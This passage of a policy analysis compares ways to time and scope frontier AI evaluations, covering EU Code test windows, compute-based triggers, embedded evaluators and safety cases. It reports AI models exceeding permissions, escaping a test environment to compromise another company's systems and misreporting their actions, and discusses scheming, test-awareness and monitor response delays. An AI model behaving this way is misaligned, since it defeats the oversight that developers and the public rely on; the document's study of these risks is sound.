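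The developer must complete a full risk assessment, which includes these tests, before it puts the model on the EU market, so the release has to wait. The *Safety & Security Chapter* (copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk) also requires the developer to report the access and resources it gave each team to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The AI Office can therefore see when an evaluator got five days, though it may learn this only around the time of the launch.

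A fixed minimum also needs a definition of a major model. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers and warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or add criteria based on capability. Without such a change, a rule designed for frontier models could impose four-week tests on much less capable ones.

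### AEF-1 and the US executive order

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, also sets minimum requirements, but for the conditions of an external test. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a list of minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. The standard recommends that developers share, where relevant, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), information about the training, their own earlier test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to do so too. These conditions protect evaluators' time, since an evaluator who spends the first week of a 20-day window asking for the system prompt has lost a quarter of it.

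In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to models for up to 30 days, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. If these are calendar days, the American maximum is almost the same length as the European minimum of 20 business days, which is about 28 calendar days. A four-week test would fit both. An evaluator who needed six weeks could ask for them under the EU Code, but the order doesn't provide for that long. The maximum gives developers some certainty about the longest delay they might face, but it doesn't guarantee evaluators any time, because participation is voluntary and a developer can offer three days or none.

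### What evaluators can do with more time

Charnock and colleagues compare short test windows of one to three weeks with windows of at least 20 business days. In a short window, evaluators mostly rely on public benchmarks, shared prompting techniques and basic attempts to break the safeguards. They can find obvious weaknesses and roughly estimate whether a model is near a threshold, but they usually cannot design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat failed runs. A longer window makes all of this possible, but it requires more supervision by the developer and may delay the release.

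The comparison draws on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It includes no experiment in which separate teams tested the same model for different lengths of time. It also assumes that staffing stays constant, so a longer window always means more expert hours. It is plausible that more time helps, but the evidence does not show that 20 days is better than 15 or 30.

The paper also proposes three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it:

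| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and versions without safety training | System prompt, safeguards, and sensitive topics in the training data | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
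| AL3 | The model's internal calculations | Contents of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The authors match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and methods that go beyond it. They present this as their own reading and expect the levels to change as practice does. Their account of AL1 is inconsistent. The table gives evaluators at least 20 business days, which the authors elsewhere expect to be enough to repeat tests or design new ones, but the accompanying text says evaluators have too little time for either.

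Better access to a model can replace some testing time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs 100 attempts to estimate that chance with a standard error of 5 percentage points, while one who sees the token probabilities can read it from a single attempt. Token probabilities help much less on a task with thousands of steps, where the model has to do the work before anyone can judge the result. If the test period is short, evaluators may also have no time to read extra documents. A minimum test period is therefore more useful when combined with a minimum level of access.

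### Time to consider the results

Evaluators can have their full 20 days and still deliver their findings too late to influence the launch. One criterion in STREAM is that the developer's public report should state how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. McCaslin and colleagues developed the standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers only reporting, so a developer that allowed a single afternoon would meet the criterion if it disclosed that.

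The EU Code counts the evaluators' analysis as part of the test period, but Appendix 3.4 sets no separate time for the developer to consider their findings. Suppose an external team reports a serious weakness on the Friday evening of its fourth week, and the launch is due on Monday. The team has had its 20 business days, but the developer has only a weekend to understand the problem, fix it and test the fix. The developer must still decide before launch that the risks are acceptable, but it would have to do so in a hurry. Even a one-week minimum between the findings and the release would close this gap, and outsiders could use STREAM's criterion to see which companies already allow that much.

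### When the model changes during the window

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the version evaluators test differs substantially from the released one. A longer window increases this risk, so a rule meant to improve the evidence could produce a thorough report on an outdated checkpoint.

One remedy is to freeze the model, as the FAA does with aircraft before its own tests. Freezing disrupts an AI developer's work less than it seems to, because the developer can keep training a copy and save the improvements for the next release. Another remedy is to allow changes and repeat the tests they could affect. The Code already takes this approach for models on the market. If a deliberate change materially alters what a model can do or tends to do, the developer must update its risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can keep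 the parts that are still valid.

The time provision is looser because Appendix 3.4 does not specify which version evaluators must have for the 20 days. A developer could hand over an early checkpoint on the first day and the final model on the eighteenth, and still count the whole period. A better rule would start the 20 days when evaluators receive a nearly finished version and restart part of the period after a major change.

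### Losing ground to rivals

A four-week test period puts a developer at a commercial disadvantage if some competitors do not have to wait. Suppose one developer has a model ready on 1 March and another on 15 March. If both must test for four weeks, they launch on 29 March and 12 April, and the first keeps its two-week lead. If the rule applies only to the first developer, its rival launches two weeks ahead of it. The first developer then loses its lead because it complied, and the public gets the less thoroughly tested model first.

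The Code reduces this problem because the Act's obligations cover the leading models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based, including the United States. But a company can launch elsewhere first, and a rival that does not sell in Europe does not have to complete the four-week test. Developers could agree on a common period among themselves. So far the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to each company's discretion.

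The delay also affects users. If a model is good at finding security flaws, for example, defenders have to wait longer to use it. The length of the delay depends on the developer's other launch preparations, because evaluators can test the model while the developer works on safeguards, documentation and server capacity. If those preparations take three weeks, a four-week test delays the launch by one week.

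### When the minimum becomes the norm

Once a rule sets a minimum, developers may treat it as the right amount for every model. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given external evaluators more than 20 business days. Their AL2, intended for large jumps in capability, has the same minimum as AL1. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations worldwide. If so, its 20 days could become the usual period in countries where the Code has no legal role.

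A fixed minimum would be an improvement for now, since some external evaluators have recently had a week or less. The risk that it is too short grows as models take on longer tasks. Models already work on some MirrorCode programs for weeks at a time, so a single run could fill most of the test period and leave no time to repeat it. The Code's wording allows for more time, because it ties the time to the risk and the novelty of the method, but evaluators would have to argue for each week beyond the familiar minimum as the launch approached.

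Regular revision of the minimum would help. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. At its median pace, OpenAI would make about nine benchmark advances between reviews. A minimum that was generous at first could be too short well before the next review, so it would be better to define it partly by the work, for example by requiring time for at least two complete runs of the longest test.

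### Time without a pass mark

A waiting period alone would give the public information about a dangerous model but would not keep it off the market. A developer could wait the full 20 days, receive alarming results and release the model anyway. In aviation, the FAA can keep an unsafe aircraft out of service by withholding its certificate.

The EU Code lets each developer set its own pass mark for release. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk, explain which it considers acceptable and add a safety margin for errors in the tests. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria, but it does not need the AI Office's approval first. The AI Office normally receives the developer's report by the day of release, and a developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report without delay. The Commission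 can intervene after release, but people may have been using the model for weeks by then.

Criteria that a developer publishes before testing are harder to loosen afterwards. STREAM asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. It also asks what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. If a company announces that a score above 60% will trigger stronger safeguards, it will have trouble explaining why 68% was acceptable without them. Publishing the limit makes the decision more honest, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is safe, because the company still chooses it.

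Test results can stop a release even when no outside rule requires it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Opponents of a fixed period can cite this as a case where a company stopped voluntarily once the results were bad enough, though the decision came only two months after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. That gave OpenAI unusual reasons for caution, and a developer without such a recent incident might have read the same results differently.

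Stopping a release would also be expensive. If the company's next model won't be ready until six weeks after the planned launch, the company would go six weeks without a new product, so it has a reason to interpret borderline results in favor of release.

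## The case for testing in proportion to what has changed

A fixed minimum gives the same four weeks to a new generation of model and to an update made with a few weeks of extra training. Supporters of proportional testing consider this wasteful. They would measure how much each model differs from the last fully evaluated one. Most models would get a quick check, with a full evaluation only if the difference exceeded a set limit, called a trigger. Aviation's changed product rule and the FDA's change control plans follow similar reasoning.

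### What the saved effort could buy

If testers know one model well and the next is nearly identical, they can predict most of its test results. A specialist who spends three weeks confirming those predictions has three fewer weeks to test a model that is really different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, similarly argued that matching safeguards to risk lets a company concentrate the strictest measures on the most dangerous models.

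Suppose, for illustration, that a full test uses 60 billion tokens. Testing all 11 OpenAI models on Epoch AI's September list would then take 660 billion. If only the 3 models that set a record triggered a full test, and the other 8 got a quick check of 5 billion tokens each, the checks would use 40 billion tokens and leave about 207 billion for each of the 3. Proportional testing can therefore allow deeper tests with the same number of tokens, but a trigger alone doesn't stop the developer from keeping the savings instead.

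### Compute multiples with a time limit

The best-known trigger uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In an example from the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency give nine times the effective compute.

The 2025 version worked in steps. Anthropic first ran automated tests in the risky subject areas, on both new and existing models. It then compared each model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as "notably more capable" if it met either of two conditions:

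- Its performance on the automated tests had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the executive in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment. In that assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen the safeguards.

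Anthropic set the time limit because people keep finding better ways to use a model after training. The company had no measure of how much these methods added, so it counted calendar months instead.

METR quotes a similar rule from Naver, a South Korean internet company. Naver aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. A three-month limit would barely reduce the number of full evaluations at OpenAI, because its advances already come almost three months apart. A six-month limit would cut the number by at least half, to two a year.

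In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the 2025 policy with version 3.0, which introduced periodic risk reports on its models (Anthropic, 2026). The company now says it cannot specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It notes that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for every release.

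Google DeepMind's policy also relies on judgement. Version 3.0 requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another only if they have "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for either.

### Cheap tests that lead to expensive ones

Other developers run a small test first and use the result to decide whether a model needs a fuller one. Microsoft checks its models for early signs of dangerous capabilities during the main stage of training, after that stage, and before release, and repeats the check at least every six months. Any model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, in which Microsoft rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical.

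G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, compares its models with other organisations' models on public benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below it. Otherwise it runs in-depth tests. This rule suits a company whose models trail the leaders, but the company with the most capable model has no stronger model to use for comparison.

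Under its policy, the coding company Magic had to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests before much further development once its models passed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. A trigger like this works only once, since it cannot help the company choose among later models that all score above 50%.

OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model it plans to release, smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The general test is whether the release has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that OpenAI's existing report on safeguards does not address.

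### The EU Code's rule on similar models

The EU Code of Practice combines light and full assessments. Developers must run the lighter tests throughout a model's life at suitable trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute, or who can use the model and with what tools. These tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations.

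The Code requires a full risk assessment before release, even for a model similar to one already judged safe. It only excuses the developer from involving external evaluators, so most of the saving comes from skipping outside testing. After release, the developer must update its report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, the developer must send the AI Office an update at least every six months.

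The concession makes sense when the two models really are similar. But the developer decides whether they are, and the rule then excludes the outsiders best placed to dispute that decision before launch.

### Three models under a fourfold trigger

Suppose a developer has fully evaluated model A. It then releases models B, C and D, with 1.5, 3 and 5 times A's effective compute.

| Model | Compared with A | Compared with the previous release | Full evaluation? |
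|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| C | 3 times | 2 times | No |
| D | 5 times | 1.67 times | Yes |

D becomes the new reference point, so the next full evaluation is due when a model reaches 20 times A's effective compute. If a full evaluation takes 20 working days and a quick check takes 2, the developer spends 26 days on the three models instead of 60. Under Naver's sixfold threshold, even D would not need a full evaluation until the three-month limit expired.

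A time limit can also change which model gets the full evaluation. Suppose the releases come ten weeks apart, so D is due about seven months after A's evaluation. A six-month limit expires while C is still the newest model, so the developer evaluates C in full. D, the most capable of the three models, then has only 1.67 times the effective compute of the last model tested, so it needs just a quick check and is released without a full evaluation.

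The result also depends on where the improvement comes from. Suppose D is C with 5% more compute, all spent on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product. D's total compute is then 3.15 times A's, which is too little to trigger the full evaluation. But if the developer measures performance instead of compute, as Anthropic did in 2025, D could easily trigger it.

Such gains can be large. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, training models to reason at length before answering was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. A gain of that size would put even B at the equivalent of 15 times A's level.

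More compute at use can improve a model's results without any change to the model. On a set of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that larger models reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although his summary gives a ratio equivalent to 25. If this trade-off holds for smaller differences, C could match D with roughly twice as many tokens. A trigger tied only to training compute would not detect this improvement, so a developer that raises a model's token limit also needs a trigger for compute at use.

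### How often developers promise to test

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' written commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and scored each policy on 65 criteria, using seven levels from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher gave the first score on the testing criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

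To get full marks on the evaluation frequency criterion, a company must schedule repeated tests by both time and growth in effective compute, and explain why it chose those intervals. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver 90% and Microsoft 75%. G42 and Magic each scored 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The other six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, scored zero. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy.

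These scores look worse than METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies address when to test, because METR counted any provision on timing, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a regular schedule. OpenAI scored zero even though its policy covers every frontier model it plans to release. A company that tests every new model needs a schedule only for models already in use, which need retesting because elicitation methods keep improving.

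A high score is also limited evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a written commitment was present, and they warn that a company could choose a poor process or fail to follow it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its policy to share evaluation results. Only Anthropic's 2025 policy received a perfect score on frequency, and that policy is no longer in force.

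### Small changes, sudden jumps and the developer's judgement

Small changes can add up. In the example, no model has more than twice the effective compute of the one before it. A developer that compared each release only with its predecessor would never reach a fourfold trigger, even after five doublings had produced a 32-fold increase. Comparing each model with the last one fully tested solves this problem for changes that effective compute measures. It does not help with a series of different changes, such as a new tool, a longer memory and a weaker filter. Each might seem harmless on its own, and it is hard to see how a developer would add them together.

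Capability can also jump without much extra training compute. Ruiloba Portilla responds that using more tokens brings diminishing returns, and that models with more training compute still do better at any given token budget. But he was writing about a proposed international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, where the concern is whether a model could match one with a thousand times its compute. His response is much less reassuring for a fourfold trigger, which a single tenfold gain would exceed.

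Supporters can reply that performance tests would catch such a jump, whatever caused it. This is a better answer, but the tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on commitments to look for unknown risks before release, and none scored above 10%.

A model's behaviour may also change when its abilities have barely changed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, although the model was only a small upgrade judging by its version number. Outsiders do not know how much effective compute separated it from GPT-6 Astra, so the case does not show that a compute trigger would have failed. But it suggests that developers should repeat behavioural tests on every release, even when they skip the more expensive capability tests.

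The hardest objection to answer is that the developer decides how similar two models are. A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "meaningful new capabilities", but the developer still has to estimate the number. Suppose it doubles its training compute and estimates that its algorithms are 1.9 times as efficient. The product is 3.8, just under the trigger of 4, so the model avoids a full evaluation. An estimate of 2.0 would have required one. A difference of about 5% in an estimate that outsiders cannot check could therefore save the developer four weeks. The 737 MAX shows how much harm can result when a manufacturer plays down a change.

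As a safeguard, the developer could give an external evaluator its calculation and the results of its quick checks before launch, which would take far less time than a full outside evaluation. A second safeguard would be to allow discretion only for adding assessments, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. Under that policy, the responsible executive could order an extra assessment but had no stated power to waive a required one.

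### Evidence that a trigger misses little

A trigger is good if fully evaluating the models it exempted would rarely have changed a decision. Developers could check this by fully evaluating a random sample of those models. Doing this after release would avoid delaying the launch, but any model they found to be dangerous would already be in public use.

If 30 such evaluations found nothing that the quick checks had missed, the true miss rate would be below about 10% with 95% confidence. A developer that let three models a year through on quick checks would need ten years to collect 30 cases. The five leading developers together make roughly 19 advances a year. If two-thirds of those models needed only a quick check, a shared audit would take a little over two years. The developers would have to agree on what counts as a miss, and they might learn little from the early cases about the models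 they were building by the end.

A developer could get evidence sooner by running the full set of tests on several saved checkpoints between two fully evaluated models and measuring how fast the dangerous-capability scores rose. Suppose the largest rise it has seen over a fourfold increase in effective compute is 12 percentage points, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is a score of 60%. If the last fully tested model scored 40%, a model just below the next trigger would probably score no more than 52%. If the last one scored 50%, the next could reach 62% without a full evaluation. Smaller increases in effective compute should therefore trigger a full evaluation as models approach a threshold.

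This method stops working once a model has crossed the highest threshold, as OpenAI's newest models have in cybersecurity. The developer then has no distance left to measure and needs to know whether the safeguards that held for the last model will hold for the new one. Testers can find out only by attacking the safeguards on the new model.

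## The case for spreading tests over training, staged release and later use

A fixed minimum and a trigger both put the main test just before a model's public release. A third view is that most of the evaluation budget should be spent at other times. Two groups hold this view for nearly opposite reasons. Some external evaluators want more testing, much of it earlier, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it. Developers and others who favour speed want a short check before release, with staged release and monitoring to catch what it misses.

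### Harm before the launch

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes his warning that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI's models carried it out during testing, not after a public release.

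Companies also use new models for their own coding and research before launch. Suppose a developer's staff start using a model on 1 March, an external team tests it from 1 April, and the launch is on 29 April. The test starts a month too late to prevent any harm from the first weeks of internal use. A longer testing window would help only if it started earlier.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the final checkpoint. A misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, for example, on whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, models can recognise when they are being tested and behave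 differently.

These are good reasons to test earlier for loss of control, but they matter less for misuse by customers. A model that could help a customer make a pathogen does most of its damage once customers can use it, so testing it shortly before release is still early enough.

### Looking inside a training run

Most developers already test some checkpoints for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how the developer trained the model. The main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities.

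According to Apollo, a scheming model can escape detection at the end of training only if it is good enough at choosing when to misbehave that nobody catches it in the act, and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier and write openly, for example, that it is pleasing its graders to protect its goals. Later training could stop the model from writing this without changing those goals.

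Apollo describes three kinds of assessment:

- **Checkpoint tests.** In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. In a better version, the evaluator can question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines the training material, including example answers, practice tasks and records of the model's attempts. This can show whether training actually rewarded deception, which a separate test cannot.
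- **Process reviews.** The developer keeps a log of what went wrong during training and how staff responded, and shares it with the evaluator.

The log matters because testing during training lets the developer train against the tests. Suppose a model's written reasoning mentions cheating in 5% of its attempts. Staff could repair the faulty grader that rewards cheating, or they could train the model on examples of clean-looking reasoning. Either fix might bring the measured rate to zero, but the second may only teach the model to stop mentioning cheating.

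Apollo expects these assessments to cause no delay, since evaluators can work while training continues. If training takes ten weeks and four weeks of outside tests follow, the launch comes in week 14. If evaluators can do three weeks of that testing on checkpoints during training, the launch comes in week 11. The saving shrinks if the final stage of training changes the model so much that evaluators have to repeat their tests. And if an assessment finds something alarming, a developer that takes it seriously will have to accept a delay.

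There is still little evidence for the approach. Apollo says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments, so the right tests are unclear even with perfect access. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if the idea is adopted. Its suggestion to begin with old training runs is sensible, because a leak about an outdated model would harm the developer much less.

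### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the first step in his plan as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, speak to staff and examine how the company deploys its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to do the same.

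Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

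Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against the company, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and automated graders reward its successes. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal calculations, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

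The fourth group, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

Apollo's four-month study lasts about one and a half times as long as OpenAI's median gap between benchmark advances, so OpenAI may well release a new model before Apollo finishes. That timing is acceptable for a study of training methods and monitoring, which carry over from one model to the next, but someone still has to test each new model before launch.

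### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

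卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* explains the procedure. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

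This proposal resembles certification in that training cannot proceed until the paperwork is complete. Unlike in certification, company executives would hold every veto, although auditors would have enough access to check the argument. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

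By November, OpenAI was describing a wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on keeping models away from the live internet and watching what they do. As a model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on the model behaving well and on controls in the surrounding system.

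OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the models under observation. Suppose a model processes 10 trillion tokens during a training run. Monitoring would then use about as much compute as processing another 2 trillion tokens, enough for 33 full evaluations of 60 billion tokens each. The size of the run is invented, but the example shows how monitoring could easily use more compute than all the tests before a release.

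### The developers' case for a short final check

Some external testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

OpenAI had already defended faster testing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It said that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests that could match this "faster cadence". Experts would still do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

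Automation can make a short test as thorough as a longer one, unless the test needs human participants or requires the model to work on one task for weeks. OpenAI's announcement gave no schedule for the deep dives, and a developer could run automated tests on many models in a row before an expert checked whether the tests still worked.

Staged release is meant to catch some of what a short test misses. Suppose a fault appears in one session out of 10,000. Testers who run 2,000 sessions have about an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. If a first group of customers then runs 50,000 sessions, the chance rises above 99%, but the fault will have occurred about five times in real use. Five occurrences may be tolerable if the model deletes a file the customer can restore, but not if it helps somebody build a weapon. Staged release also works only if someone notices the fault and the developer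 is willing to stop.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave selected organisations a head start and limited cybersecurity work in the public version. A head start of a few days leaves little time to find, understand and fix a rare fault. The limits probably reduced the risk more, but they depend on the model continuing to refuse determined users, which OpenAI had to test before the launch.

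Supporters of speed also point to what users lose by waiting. If every OpenAI model spent four extra weeks in testing, the company could still release as many models a year, each four weeks later. With a new model about every 78 days, users would be one model behind roughly 36% of the time. For many users, that means slightly worse help with the same work. They lose more when the new model can speed up medical research that the old one could not help with.

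The strongest evidence against a very short check comes from OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September, exceeded its permissions and, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Internal tests found both faults after training. OpenAI now says that its new safety requirements slow its releases, a more cautious position than the one it argued in April 2025.

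### Reports and audits that follow the calendar

Some duties recur at regular intervals whether or not a developer has a new model to release. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

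The table compares these intervals with the typical seven weeks between changes of leader on Epoch AI's index.

| Duty | Interval | Changes of leader in that time |
|---|---|---|
| California's summaries on internal use | 3 months | about 2 |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | about 2 to 4 |
| Illinois's audits | 1 year | about 7 |

The comparison makes the reports look slower than they are, because each report covers one developer, while the lead changes among several. OpenAI and Anthropic each typically beat their own previous benchmark results after a little less than three months. A quarterly report would therefore cover about one new generation, and an annual audit would cover four or five.

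An audit that mainly listed test scores would be out of date within weeks, but one that checked whether monitoring covered every internal use, or whether staff answered alarms on time, would stay useful for longer. So annual audits suit questions about a company's procedures, and quarterly reports can follow the models more closely.

These three duties can still leave a gap between reports. If a developer files a report on 1 March and starts using a much stronger model internally on 5 March, its next report may not be due until June, and none of the duties requires it to hold the model back until then. They work best as a supplement to tests that a developer must finish before a particular decision.

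### When continuous testing should stop

A four-week testing window ends on a known date, but with continuous testing there is always another checkpoint to examine or another month of customer use to study. A developer could collect worrying results for months without reaching a point where it had to act on them.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a harmless checkpoint 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a developer that tests 20 harmless checkpoints has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Staff who expect false alarms may start to explain away real warnings.

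A second test of every flagged checkpoint would cut the chance of a false alarm during the run to about 5%. But if each test catches a real fault 80% of the time, requiring two positive results lowers the detection rate to 64%. The developer has to choose between more false alarms and more missed faults before training starts, when it does not yet know which choice would favor it.

Safety cases provide the missing stopping points, because a run cannot continue until the reviewers accept the argument. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since suggested that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and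 other evaluations.

Perplexity is convenient because a developer can measure it throughout training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone would therefore miss those improvements, much as one based on training compute would. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

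### Open weights and late alarms

Staged release and monitoring both depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up that control. Anyone can then copy the weights, run them privately and remove the safeguards. If the developer finds a dangerous capability a week later, it cannot get the copies back.

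Such a developer could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, and publish the weights only after studying how people used it. This would reveal many ordinary faults, but it would give less evidence of what the model could do after somebody removed its safeguards and trained it further. Evaluators would have to test that directly before publication. For open weights, most of the budget for dangerous-capability tests should therefore still be spent before the weights are released.

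Even on the developer's own servers, monitoring usually detects a problem after it has begun. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full time, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 360,000 more tokens before anyone stops it, and a capable agent could do a great deal of damage with that many.

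OpenAI addresses this by combining monitoring with containment, so that a model can reach little in that hour. It also has its strongest models attack the containment to find weak points. This approach is reasonable during training, when the company can cut a model off from the internet. It does not work as well after release, because customers want agents that can use websites, email and company databases.

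### The independence of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators get their access, and sometimes their funding, from the company they are assessing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they can interview. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Evaluators who see only approved people and documents may never find out what they need to ask about.

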